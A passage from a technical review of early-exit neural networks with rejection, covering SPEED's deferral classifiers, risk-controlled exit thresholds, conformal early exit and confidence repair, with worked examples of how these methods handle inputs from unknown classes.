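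PABEE with rejection is the more useful comparison for an early-exit network because its inputs can leave early with a label but not with a rejection. The recalculated gap between it and SPEED is about 1.6 points at almost the same coverage. The two methods also have different exit rules, so the deferral classifiers may not account for the whole gap.

The speed figure means that an input passes through about 5.9 of the 12 layers on average. It counts a rejected input as finished, which leaves out the time the expert takes. The paper also assumes that the expert always gives the right label. Both assumptions would have been optimistic in the Thai clinics.

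### New material with the same labels

To see how SPEED handles unfamiliar material, Bajpai and Hanawal trained it on one dataset, such as film reviews, and tested it on another, such as Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants. Over ten such pairs, SPEED had a selective risk of 13.2% at 79.1% coverage. Last-layer rejection had 15.8% at 77.7%, and plain BERT had 23.9% (the paper prints 21.3%, which doesn't match its individual results). SPEED's advantage is therefore larger on unfamiliar material.

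The paper calls the increase in risk minimal, but the results for Yelp reviews show how large it can be:

| Training data | Selective risk on Yelp | Coverage on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1.7% | 82.3% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 9.0% | 82.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 13.5% | 82.1% |

The network labels the same share of reviews in all three cases, but five to eight times as many of the labels are wrong after training on films. The share may be so steady partly because Bajpai and Hanawal chose thresholds that made SPEED comparable with its competitors. Even so, an operator who monitored only the rejection rate would not notice the extra errors.

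None of these tests includes an unknown class. Hotel reviews, like film reviews, are positive or negative. A test with unknown inputs would give the film-review classifier text that fits neither label, such as a bus timetable. In two of the ten pairs, the labels correspond only loosely, because one dataset labels whether two sentences mean the same thing and the other labels whether one follows from the other. SPEED's two highest risks, 18.8% and 21.4%, come from these pairs, but every input still has a correct label that the network could choose.

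The same limit applies to the image tests in the paper's appendix. They use MobileNet, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object. Bajpai and Hanawal blurred the test images to imitate changed conditions.

| Test images | Risk with no rejection | Last-branch rejection: risk / coverage | SPEED: risk / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 7.5% | 4.8% / 93.4% | 4.1% / 95.3% |
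| CIFAR-10, heaviest blur | 21.7% | 16.2% / 83.9% | 13.8% / 85.2% |
| Caltech-256, clean | 21.7% | 16.5% / 89.8% | 14.8% / 89.3% |
| Caltech-256, heaviest blur | 28.4% | 21.2% / 82.3% | 18.5% / 81.8% |

The gains are modest, between 0.7 and 2.7 points. On clean CIFAR-10 images, SelectiveNet, an older method that trains a network to reject at the end, had a slightly lower risk than SPEED (3.9%), though it labelled fewer images. At the heaviest blur, SPEED rejected about three times as many CIFAR-10 images as it did without blur, but its selective risk still more than tripled. Blurring doesn't change an image's class, so these images are like the bus in fog, not the tractor.

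These results may not carry over to unknown classes, because a hardness label depends on the probability a branch gives to the true class, and an unknown input's true class is not among the branch's outputs. Each deferral classifier is a single linear layer, so it separates easy from hard known examples with one flat boundary. An image of a tractor, an unknown class, gets a low hardness score if its embedding lies among those of easy buses. An embedding far from all the known examples can fall on either side of the boundary, because the score doesn't measure distance from the training data.

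SPEED may still reject many unknown inputs, because some will resemble known inputs that are hard to classify. To test this, one could train it without a few classes and count how many images from those classes each branch labels.

### How accurate the check has to be

Bajpai and Hanawal also show how accurate a deferral classifier must be to keep a branch's selective risk below a target *γ* (Lemma 3.1). In the lemma, *q* is the share of the branch's answers that are wrong, and *d* is the deferral classifier's error rate.

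A wrong answer gets out when the branch errs and the deferral classifier fails to notice, which happens in a share *qd* of cases. A right answer gets out when the branch is correct and the deferral classifier agrees that the input is easy, a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). The requirement on selective risk is therefore

*qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)) < *γ*.

Taking the reciprocal of both sides and subtracting one gives

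(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) / (*qd*) > 1/*γ* − 1,

and solving for *d* gives the lemma:

*d* < 1 / (1 + (1/*γ* − 1) · *q*/(1 − *q*)).

In the paper's example, the branch is wrong 20% of the time and the target error rate is 10%, so the bound is 1/(1 + 9 × 0.25), or about 0.31. The paper rounds this to 0.30 and calls it easy to meet, since a deferral classifier with 70% accuracy would be enough.

If a branch gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, a deferral classifier with a 30% error rate lets through 560 of the right answers and 60 of the 200 wrong ones, so the risk is 60/620, or 9.7%. But the classifier also rejects 380 inputs, including 240 that the branch had classified correctly, which makes it less attractive than the risk alone suggests. The lemma puts no limit on such losses.

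The bound becomes looser as *γ* rises, not tighter as the paper states. For the same branch, a 20% target allows a deferral error of up to 50%, while a 5% target allows only about 17%.

The proof also gives the deferral classifier the same error rate on right and wrong answers, which few real classifiers would have. With separate rates, let *m* be the share of wrong answers it misses and *r* the share of right answers it rejects. The condition becomes

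*m* < (*γ* / (1 − *γ*)) · ((1 − *q*) / *q*) · (1 − *r*).

For the same branch and target, a deferral classifier that rejects only 5% of right answers can miss up to 42% of wrong ones and still meet the target. Stating the requirement as these two rates is more useful because an engineer can measure each one separately and see how many right answers are lost to rejection.

A harder problem is that SPEED trains its deferral classifiers to separate easy inputs from hard ones, while the proof assumes they separate right answers from wrong ones. A deferral classifier's accuracy in training is therefore not the *d* in the lemma. Even one that separated easy from hard perfectly would still let some errors through, because an easy input can get a wrong label.

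A second theorem extends the bound to the whole network by using the worst branch and the worst deferral classifier. If the branch error is 30% and the target is 10%, the deferral error must be below 0.21. The proof assumes that the chance of reaching and leaving each branch is constant, which Bajpai and Hanawal acknowledge may not always hold. Both results also assume the error rates are already known, so they are not statistical guarantees based on held-out data.

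### What happens when the inputs are unknown

If every input is unknown, every label the branch can give is wrong, so *q* is 1. The selective risk is then *d*/*d*, or 100%, for any deferral classifier that lets anything through. The bound on *d* shrinks to zero as *q* approaches 1, so only a perfect deferral classifier can meet the target, and it does so by labelling nothing.

When all inputs are unknown, every label is false, so selective risk is by definition 100% for any rejection method that accepts any of them. Rejection can still reduce the number of false labels. On 1,000 unknown inputs, a deferral classifier with a 1% error rate allows 10 false labels, while one with a 50% error rate allows 500. For a stream like this, the relevant measure is the share of unknown inputs that get a label.

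Real streams are mixtures. If *u* is the share of unknown inputs among those that the branch is ready to label, and the branch is wrong on 20% of the known ones, then *q* = *u* + 0.2(1 − *u*). This is what a 10% risk target then requires:

| Share of unknown inputs | Branch error *q* | Highest deferral error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 24% | 26% |
| 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 7% |
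| 90% | 92% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | none |

At 5% the requirement is only a little stricter than before, provided that the deferral classifier recognises unknown inputs as well as it recognises known errors. Its training does not ensure this. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are on unknown inputs and the deferral classifier has a 30% error rate on the other 950, it lets through 57 wrong answers and 532 right ones from those 950, a risk of 9.7%. The risk rises to 11.9% if it also lets through 30% of the unknown inputs, and to 15.4% if it lets through 80% of them. A test without unknown inputs would measure 9.7% in both cases.

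### Comparing the order of checks

An early branch produces a confidence score, and a separate check flags the input if it seems hard or lies far from the training data. The design determines how the classifier uses these two results.

| At an early branch | Confidence first | Rejection check first | Rejection only at the last branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, suspicious | label | reject | label |
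| Confident, not suspicious | label | label | label |
| Unsure, suspicious | reject | reject | next branch |
| Unsure, not suspicious | next branch | next branch | next branch |

Changing the order affects only the first row. That row includes the confident errors that the check can detect, but also known inputs that look odd even though the branch classified them correctly. In the second row, every design labels the input, so they all label a tractor as a bus if it looks like an ordinary bus to both the branch and the check.

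Whether running the check first is worthwhile depends on how many inputs are unknown. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pictures, 500 are unknown. Branch 1 is confident on 30% of the unknown pictures and 60% of the known ones. The check flags half of the unknown pictures and 5% of the known ones, whether or not the branch is confident. Running the check first prevents 75 false labels on unknown pictures but rejects 285 more known ones, about four for each false label prevented. If only 100 of the 10,000 pictures are unknown, it prevents 15 false labels and rejects 297 more known pictures, about 20 for each false label prevented.

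The quality of the check matters as much. In the first case, a check that flags only 10% of unknown pictures prevents 15 of 150 false labels, while still making the same 285 rejections. The distance check of Dymond and colleagues was only slightly better than guessing at branch 1, so moving it ahead of the entropy check there would probably achieve little. Moving it would make more sense at the deeper branches, where it works better.

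### An intrusion detector that rejects only at its last branch

Some designers leave the early branches unchanged and add rejection at the end. *An Early Exit Deep Neural Network for Fast Inference Intrusion Detection* (Simioni, Viegas and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a system that monitors network traffic for attacks. The system runs on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It turns 58 measurements of each connection into a small grid, which a two-branch version of the image classifier AlexNet labels "normal" or "attack".

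Branch 1 comes after the first convolutional layer and takes 2.67 milliseconds. Reaching the last branch takes 135.46 milliseconds, about 50 times as long. A connection exits at branch 1 if the confidence is above 90.28% for "normal" or 83.74% for "attack". The last branch rejects a connection unless the confidence is above 92.14% for "normal" or 87.76% for "attack". An optimiser set all four thresholds to balance processing time against errors, while requiring the last branch to accept at least 90% of the connections that reach it.

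At the chosen setting, the system's processing time is about 16% of the way from the fastest possible to the slowest, so roughly 16% of connections reach the last branch and 84% leave at branch 1. Since the last branch may reject at most a tenth of what it receives, the system rejects no more than about 1.6% of all connections in the tuning data. Errors that the last branch doesn't reject, and all errors at branch 1, go out as ordinary labels. The error rate, which is the average of the false-alarm and missed-attack rates, was 6.6%.

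When only the last branch can reject, a stricter rejection threshold can affect only the connections that reach that branch. To check more connections, the operator would have to raise the thresholds at branch 1. Each additional 1% of connections sent to the last branch adds about 1.3 milliseconds to an average of roughly 24, so improving safety this way slows the classifier. A rejection check at branch 1 would avoid much of this delay if it worked well enough at such a shallow depth.

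Simioni and colleagues trained the detector on January 2016 traffic from a link between Japan and the United States, then ran it for the rest of the year without updates. Network traffic changes constantly, and the false-alarm rate of the ordinary AlexNet rose by up to 25% by November. The new system's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.03 higher on average. It needed about a quarter of the processing time over the year.

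This is a good test of changing conditions, and a year of real traffic is more convincing than artificial blur. But the study didn't hold back any type of attack from training to see how the detector would classify it. With only two labels, even a completely new attack has a correct label, "attack", so it isn't strictly an unknown input, though it can cause the same harm. If it resembles ordinary web traffic closely enough for branch 1 to classify it as normal with 91% confidence, it exits within three milliseconds and the rejection rule never runs. The reference labels also come from algorithms that detect anomalies without human labels, so any attack they missed counts as normal traffic in the results.

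### A traffic-sign classifier that rejects 1.6% of signs

*Combining Early Exit and Selective Prediction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bouraoui, Jerad and Castrillon, 2025) describes a system that reads road signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Modules that estimate uncertainty let the system either abstain or continue to deeper layers when confidence is low. The abstract reports 90.3% accuracy, a 1.6% abstention rate and an average depth of 1.20.

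If depth counts branches, at least 80% of signs must leave at branch 1, because each sign that goes deeper adds at least one to its own depth and the average is only 0.20 above the minimum. The system is clearly fast. Whether it is reliable depends partly on what the accuracy is a share of, which the abstract doesn't specify. For 1,000 signs, the two possibilities are:

| Accuracy is a share of | Correct | Rejected | Wrong label | Selective risk |
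|---|---|---|---|---|
| all signs | 903 | 16 | 81 | 8.2% |
| signs that got a label | 889 | 16 | 95 | 9.7% |

On either reading, the system gives at least five wrong labels for every sign it rejects. Even if it would have mislabelled all 16 rejected signs, rejection prevented at most about one error in six. A low rejection rate is useful in a car, where there is no time to consult a person, but at this error rate it suggests that the rejection rule is too lenient. Bouraoui and colleagues describe the result as fast and reliable. It may be good enough for a system that informs a driver, but a car that brakes or accelerates according to the label would need far fewer errors.

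The abstract mentions no signs from outside the label list. On a real road, typical off-target inputs would include temporary roadworks signs, foreign signs and advertisements shaped like signs. A 1.6% abstention rate on known signs doesn't show how many of these the classifier would label.

Stopping early is also a problem in road scenes because one picture often contains several signs. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) describes a detector that originally made one exit decision for the whole picture. As soon as an early branch found one sign with a probability above 0.5, the detector reported it and stopped. An easy speed-limit sign could therefore end the computation before the deeper layers had found a small, half-hidden stop sign. A rejection check on the whole picture could fail in the same way, by accepting the picture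 because some parts of it are familiar.

The final version decides separately for each cell of a grid laid over the picture. A cell exits with a sign if the probability is at least 0.5, continues if it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and drops out if it is below 0.1. This fixes the problem of several signs in one picture but is slightly slower. However, a dropped cell is treated as containing no sign, and nobody is asked to check it. If an unfamiliar sign scores 0.08 at the first branch, the deeper layers never process it.

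## What a statistical guarantee on early exits covers

The error limit that Bajpai and Hanawal proved for SPEED is useful only if an engineer already knows how often each branch and each check is wrong. Risk control, a group of statistical methods, can set a threshold without those error rates. It uses held-out pictures, called the calibration set, and corrects for the chance that they were unusually easy. (This is different from calibrating a branch's confidence, which changes the confidence scores.) *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) applied risk control to early exits on images and text. Its guarantee limits the harm done by stopping early. A wrong label on an unknown input is usually a different kind of harm, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

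### The gap between the early answer and the full network's

Let the loss be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The performance-gap risk is the average, over all inputs, of

loss of the early answer − loss of the full network's answer.

For a single picture, the difference is 1 if the early answer is wrong and the full network is right, −1 if the early answer is right and the full network is wrong, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The −1 case happens because deeper layers sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A network that is right on 80% of pictures at full depth and on 76% with early exits has a gap of 4 percentage points, although 24% of its answers with early exits are wrong.

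The consistency risk replaces the true label with the full network's label, so it needs no labelled images. With this loss, it is the share of inputs on which the early exit and the full network give different answers. It is never smaller than the performance gap, because it also counts cases where the early answer was better.

### Calibrating a threshold on 100 pictures

Jazbec and colleagues use one exit threshold for all branches. To choose it, they compute the measured risk on the calibration set at each candidate threshold, and take the lowest one that satisfies

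(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × measured risk + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ target,

where *n* is the number of calibration pictures and *B* is the largest possible loss. With 100 pictures, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 5%, the measured risk may be at most 4.05%. The formula in effect adds one more picture with the worst possible loss. Four net extra errors become 5/101, or 4.95%, which passes, while five become 6/101, or 5.94%, which fails.

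Suppose the 100 pictures give these counts:

| Exit threshold | Early wrong, full right | Early right, full wrong | Measured risk | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 2 | 7% | no |
| 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 5% | no |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 4% | yes |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1% | yes |

The network would use 0.8, the lowest threshold that passes, because a lower threshold saves more computation. Without the correction, it would have used 0.7. If no threshold passes, every picture goes through the full network.

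This procedure controls the risk in expectation. If many engineers each drew their own calibration set, the average risk of their thresholds would be at most 5%, but half of them could have 2% and the other half 8%. An engineer who has only one calibration set may prefer control with high probability. The method for this uses the sample to compute an upper limit on the true risk at each threshold, and it accepts a threshold only if the limit is below the target there and at every higher threshold. In the experiments, at least 90% of calibration sets should yield a threshold that meets the target. Both proofs assume that deeper branches are better on average, but not necessarily on every image.

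Jazbec and colleagues tested four early-exit networks on ImageNet. These are the average reductions in the number of layers used when the performance gap is controlled:

| Calibration pictures | Target | Control in expectation | Control with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 61% | 46% |
| 100 | 1% | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 64% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 38% |

The measured gap on test pictures stayed within the target throughout. At a 1% target, 100 pictures are too few for the stronger guarantee, so nothing exits early. With 1,000 pictures and a 5% target, the stronger guarantee reduces the time saved only slightly. This is a good result for an operator who wants to save time without losing much accuracy.

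### Why an unknown input adds nothing to the risk

If a network trained on buses, bicycles and cars receives a picture of a tractor, branch 1 might label it "car". The full network would also have given it one of the three labels, so both answers are wrong and each has a loss of 1. The difference in loss is 0, the same as for a bus that both classify correctly. This is true at every threshold, even one that lets every picture exit at branch 1. The guarantee can therefore hold even if every tractor gets a known label.

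The consistency risk has nearly the same problem. If branch 1 and the full network both label a tractor "car", the loss is 0. If their labels differ, the loss is 1, which pushes calibration toward a higher threshold. But a higher threshold only sends more tractors to the full network, which mislabels them too.

Adding unknown pictures to the calibration set weakens the guarantee on known classes if the loss stays the same. In the example above, the rule allows four net extra errors in 100 pictures. If all 100 are of known classes, the gap on known classes is at most 4%. If 50 are unknown, they add nothing to the loss, so all four errors can fall on the 50 known pictures, a gap of 8%. The rule may then set a lower threshold, which also makes the unknown pictures exit earlier.

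Jazbec and colleagues state that both risks are "quite agnostic" to how well the network performs, and they show this in an experiment with a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. On Cityscapes, a set of photographs of real streets, one version with a 1% target and the stronger guarantee saved only 6% of layers. They then retrained the network on scenes from the video game GTA5, where it performed much worse and its deeper branches were hardly better than its early ones. The 1% target became easy to meet, and the savings were high.

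The gap would be more informative if the last branch could reject inputs. If the full network rejects the tractor with a loss of 0 and branch 1 labels it a car, the gap is 1. But if the last branch accepts 60% of similar unknown objects, as the CLIP-based detector did on the hard ImageNet test, an earlier branch that labels those objects too still adds nothing to the gap.

Jazbec and colleagues also control the Brier loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted class probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the true class and 0 for the others). For an unknown input, one could set every ideal probability to 0, making the loss the sum of the squared probabilities. A branch that gives the tractor a 0.987 probability of being a bus would then have a loss of about 0.97, while a full network that spreads its probability 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 would have a loss of 0.34. The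 gap of 0.63 would penalize the early branch's unwarranted confidence. But if the full network were equally confident, the gap would again be zero.

### One source of pictures, and one average

The guarantee also requires that calibration pictures and later pictures be drawn independently from the same distribution. The training pictures may come from a different one. A calibration set from sunny days doesn't support a guarantee for fog. In the Thai clinics, a calibration set photographed in dark rooms would not have represented pictures taken in brighter rooms. If tractors pass the camera every day but were absent from the calibration set, the assumption is false.

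Even when the assumption holds, the risk is an average over all inputs, and a bad branch can hide in it. Consider 1,000 pictures in a network with three branches:

| Branch | Pictures answered | Net extra errors | Gap at that branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 3 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

A network can meet a 5% target overall even if 30 of the 100 images that leave at branch 1 would have been classified better at full depth. Similarly, if bicycles make up 1% of the inputs and early exits cause every one to be misclassified, the overall gap from full-depth performance rises by only one percentage point. Jazbec and colleagues suggest separate control at each exit as future work.

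### A loss that charges for unknown inputs

Risk control doesn't require the loss to be a gap. An engineer could instead charge 1 for a wrong label on a known picture, 1 for any label on an unknown picture and 0.05 for rejecting a known picture. Correct labels and rejected unknowns would cost nothing. Suppose a calibration set has 950 known and 50 unknown pictures, and the engineer tries three rejection rules:

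| Rule | Unknowns labelled | Knowns mislabelled | Knowns rejected | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 | 40 | 50 | 0.073 |
| Medium | 15 | 20 | 200 | 0.045 |
| Strict | 5 | 8 | 700 | 0.048 |

Rejecting every picture would give a loss of 950 × 0.05 / 1,000, or 0.0475, so the strict rule is slightly worse than not using the classifier at all.

The average loss first falls and then rises as the rule becomes stricter. Both procedures of Jazbec and colleagues require a risk that never rises with the threshold, so neither applies directly. The engineer could set separate limits for false labels and for rejections, or use Learn-then-Test, which treats each threshold as a statistical hypothesis and works even if the risk sometimes rises. Jazbec and colleagues found that Learn-then-Test saves less computation than their two procedures when the risk never rises.

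*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar change for language models. When a user supplies misleading material with a question, such as wrongly labelled examples, later layers tend to do worse than earlier ones. The full network's answer is then a poor baseline for judging an early answer, so Wynn and colleagues use the answer the model gives without the extra material. The system also falls back on that answer when no layer is confident enough. They calibrate on a mixture of helpful and harmful material, and use Learn-then-Test because their risk also rises and falls.

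Learn-then-Test needs losses between 0 and 1, but here they run from −1 to 1, and earlier work replaced negative losses with zero. Wynn and colleagues instead convert each loss to (loss + 1)/2 and rescale the target the same way, so a target of 5% becomes 0.525. Negative losses, which occur when the extra material helped, therefore still count. They report a speedup of more than 50% over previous approaches on nine tasks, with the risk still under control. Their questions all have correct answers, so the harmful material isn't an unknown class, but the same idea applies to image classifiers. The safe fallback could be rejection, and a limit of zero would then mean that the system does no worse on average than sending every picture to a person.

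The guarantee requires a calibration set that contains unknown pictures of the right kind and in the right proportion. If 1% of a camera's pictures are unknown, a random set of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unknown pictures get a label, an engineer needs about 300 unknown pictures, none of which get one. At that rate, this means collecting and checking around 30,000 pictures. Using handwritten digits as the unknowns would be easier but misleading. Suppose 5% of inputs are unknown, and the detector accepts almost no digits but 60% of unknown objects that resemble the known classes. Accepted unknowns would add almost nothing to the error rate in calibration, but three percentage points in use if the unknown inputs there are such objects.

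### Controlling errors at each exit

*SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each branch and aims to limit that branch's selective risk. This risk counts every wrong label the branch gives, without subtracting the full network's errors, so a tractor in the calibration set would count as an error if the branch labelled it. On CIFAR-100 with a 5% target, the observed risk was 4.8%, compared with 6.8% for a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 and 7.5% for an entropy threshold. The network used 41% less depth than a full run.

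Khazem's proof does not fully support the theorem. The theorem is about selective risk, but Khazem then describes it as controlling a "confidence shortfall", where the true class gets too low a probability, and argues that the two go together in practice. The result also needs an extra argument because standard conformal risk control limits an average over all inputs, while selective risk is a ratio whose denominator changes with the threshold.

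Another weakness is that Khazem calibrates each branch on all the pictures, not just those that reach it. Suppose two branches are tested separately on the same 1,000 pictures. Branch 1 accepts 400 and gets 20 wrong, and branch 2 accepts 600 and gets 30 wrong, so each has an error rate of 5%. Branch 2's 600 include all 400 that branch 1 accepts, and branch 2 gets only two of those wrong. In use, branch 1 answers those 400 first, so branch 2 answers only the other 200, with 28 errors, or 14%. Together the branches make 48 errors on 600 pictures, or 8%. Khazem acknowledges that a limit for the whole network needs an additional correction.

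The tests under changed conditions used CIFAR-10 images with simulated weather, blur and noise. Khazem writes that the thresholds "reject" such images at early exits, but the rejected images pass to deeper layers, and the last exit labels every image that reaches it. The experiments included no unknown classes.

### Sets of labels that remain valid at any exit

*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) addresses how to choose among branches in conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one. In its example, a guarantee that holds for each branch fails for the system as a whole. With two possible labels, each of three branches returns only the wrong label on 10% of inputs, a different 10% for each branch, and both labels on the rest, so each branch's sets contain the true label 90% of the time. A system that stops at the first set with a single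 label stops early only when that label is wrong, so its sets contain the true label 70% of the time.

They solve this by giving each label its worst score so far. For label *y* at branch *ℓ*, the score is

*A*ℓ(*x*, *y*) = the largest of −log *p*ⱼ(*y* | *x*) over branches *j* = 1, …, *ℓ*.

The system computes the final branch's score for the true label of each calibration example. With 500 examples and a 90% target, the 451st smallest score becomes the threshold for every branch. A label stays in the set only while its score is at or below this threshold, so deeper branches can remove labels but never restore them. Any early set therefore contains the final set, which contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

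Across eight combinations of text task and model, 90.1% of the sets contained the true label, compared with 81.4% when Habib and Shihab calibrated each branch separately. The method with the higher coverage took 71% of the full running time, while separate calibration took 51%. On CIFAR-100, with 24 exits and stopping allowed once a set had four labels or fewer, 90.2% of the sets contained the true label. These sets averaged 2.76 labels and took 57% of the full running time.

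The older remedy is to divide the permitted 10% error rate among the exits. This fails when there are many exits and few calibration examples. With twelve exits, each gets 0.83%, but 100 calibration examples can't support a rate below 1/101 (about 0.99%), so the method returns all 100 classes. The new method's average prediction set grew only from 3.02 to 3.11 labels as the number of exits rose from 4 to 24.

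No set can contain the true label of an unknown input, and the guarantee again requires later inputs to resemble the calibration set. But the sets could give a useful warning. Suppose the threshold means that a label needs a probability of at least 0.30 at every branch, and a tractor arrives:

| Branch | Bus | Car | Bicycle | Labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | bus, car |
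| 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | car |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |

At branch 3 the set is empty, which suggests that the object fits none of the classes. A system that stops when one label is left outputs "car" at branch 2, before reaching branch 3. Habib and Shihab's image tests use CIFAR-100 and ImageNet pictures of known classes, so they don't show how often this would happen.

Adding rejection changes what the 90% means. If a rejection counts as returning every label, it can never be an error, so all the errors fall on the remaining answers. For two classes, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derived the error rate among inputs that get exactly one label:

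(*ε* − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets,

where *ε* is the permitted share of sets that miss the true label. With *ε* at 5% and 1% of sets empty, the error rate is 5% if 80% of inputs get a single label, but 10% if only 40% do.

An operator can estimate the error rate among single-label sets without knowing the true labels, by counting the empty and single-label sets. Unknown inputs can make this estimate misleading. Suppose 1,000 known inputs produce 10 empty sets and 800 single labels, 40 of them wrong, so the estimate of 5% is correct. Then 50 unknown inputs produce 10 more empty sets and 40 more single labels, all of them wrong. The estimate still assumes that 5% of the sets, now 52.5 of 1,050, omit the true label. It therefore falls to (52.5 − 20)/840, or 3.9%, while the true error rate rises to 80/840, or 9.5%.

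### Adjusting the threshold after installation

Some systems are used on data that differs from their calibration data. *LYNX* (2025), which decides when a language model can stop reasoning, calibrates once on general mathematics problems and reuses the thresholds on other tasks. This is convenient, but the paper acknowledges that it may make the guarantee less accurate. It recommends recalibrating on examples from the new task when requirements are stricter.

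*Beyond Greedy Exits* keeps adjusting the exit threshold during use, without needing true labels. It treats the choice of threshold as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and gradually favours those with the best rewards. The options are ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1.0. The reward is the branch's confidence multiplied by a learned reliability score, minus a penalty for each layer used. The system gives rarely tried thresholds a bonus so that it keeps testing them.

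The paper proves a limit on the error rate, but the limit holds only if the reliability score is close to the true chance of being right, and only over a long run of inputs. If each of nine thresholds earns 0.1 less than the best one, the proof allows each of them up to about 7,400 uses in the first 10,000 inputs, so together they could still take every input. Over a million inputs, it allows about 11,000 uses each, or 10% of inputs in total. The system probably learns faster in practice, but a camera whose conditions change every few hours may never see enough inputs under the same conditions for the limit to be useful.

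The adaptive system captioned noisy photographs better than the fixed-threshold method of Jazbec and colleagues, with captions scored by their similarity to human ones. As the noise increased, the adaptive system stayed about 3 points behind the full network, while the fixed-threshold method fell from 8 points behind to 12. The fixed-threshold method also sped up, from 1.47 to 1.68 times the full network's speed, so it was exiting at earlier layers as its captions got worse.

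Results were less encouraging on summaries of conversations, where all four methods missed the target of a 1% performance gap. The adaptive system's gap was 1.5%, and the gap for Jazbec and colleagues' method was 4.2%. Their method should rarely miss by so much if its assumptions hold, so the calibration and test data may have differed, or the setup may have departed from the original method.

A caption test with unfamiliar objects is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing an unknown class. The adaptive system scored 122.7 and the full network scored 124.8. But a captioning model can use any word in its vocabulary, so even an unfamiliar object has a correct description.

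The reliability score is also unlikely to reveal that an object is unknown, because the network that computes it receives only the class probabilities and the branch number. A tractor that gets 0.987 for "bus" has the same score as a real bus with the same probabilities at the same branch. If that score is high, the system receives a high reward for labelling the tractor at branch 1, and the rewards from a steady stream of such tractors do not push the threshold up.

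## Repairing the confidence on which a branch exits

A risk-controlled threshold works with whatever confidence scores the branches produce. If a branch gives high scores to many wrong answers, the threshold has to be high, and few images exit early. Researchers have therefore tried to repair the scores themselves. Their networks became faster or more accurate on known classes, but that doesn't show that they became safer on unknown ones.

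### Confident mistakes at early branches

Lin, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Branch Classifiers of Multi-exit Architectures*, compared simple and complex branches on a ResNet-18 that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They added three branches before the final classifier. The simplest branches average each of a layer's measurements over the whole image and apply one linear layer. More complex branches first run the measurements through one to four extra blocks of layers. For each branch, they plotted the highest class probability for right and wrong answers.

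Simple branches at early positions gave low scores, and the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. A simple branch at the third position did better but still needed a fairly high threshold, which left many images for the final classifier. The complex branches separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well.

Better branches also led to lower thresholds. Lin, Ji and colleagues searched for the thresholds that minimized computation while keeping the network's accuracy at about 68.9%. The first branch's threshold was 0.50 when it had two extra blocks and 0.40 when it had four. With four, the average computation was about a third below that of the plain network. Depending on the design, 35% to 71% of pictures left at the first branch. This works well for known classes, but the search used only known pictures, so it did not account for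 the higher threshold needed to keep a tractor from getting a label. At a threshold of 0.40, the tractor needs to resemble one class only weakly to get a label.

Overconfidence at early exits also occurs in text models. *Beyond Greedy Exits* measured it in BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, on a task with two possible answers. The first three layers had learned little and mostly gave each answer a probability of about 0.5. At layer 4, about 12% of the examples got a probability above 0.7 for the wrong answer, so with an exit threshold of 0.7 they could exit there with a wrong label. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) calls confidence thresholds "brittle" because examples exit too soon at overconfident branches unless an engineer tunes each threshold on held-out data.

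Bajpai and Hanawal's deferral classifiers add a second check without changing the branch's confidence. The alternative is to change how the branch computes its confidence.

### Averaging over uncertain weights and earlier branches

In *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023) start from a trained MSDNet, the kind of early-exit network that MOOD also used. They change only how each branch turns its embedding into class probabilities, without retraining the network.

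An ordinary branch has one fixed set of weights in its last linear layer. Slightly different weights might fit the training data almost as well but give an unusual picture very different scores. The repair takes this into account:

1. For each branch, estimate how quickly the fit to the training data gets worse as the last layer's weights move away from their trained values. Weights that can move a long way without much harm are uncertain. The result is a bell curve over possible weights, called a Laplace approximation.
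2. For a new picture, convert this into a bell curve over the raw class scores. The curve is wider when the picture's embedding points in a direction that the training data rarely covered.
3. Draw 50 sets of scores from the curve. Divide each set by a constant called the temperature, apply softmax, and average the resulting probabilities.
4. Average these probabilities with those of the earlier branches, giving more weight to branches that take more computation to reach.

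The third step lowers confidence when the scores are uncertain. For example, at a temperature of 1, raw scores of 6 for bus and 1 for each of the other two classes give a confidence of 0.987. If three draws put the bus score at 10, 6 and 2 and leave the other scores at 1, the probabilities of "bus" are 0.9998, 0.987 and 0.576, which average 0.85. The average bus score is still 6, but a probability can't rise above 1, so the low draw lowers the average probability more than the high draw raises it.

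The fourth step uses a weighted average. At branch *k*, the probability of a class is

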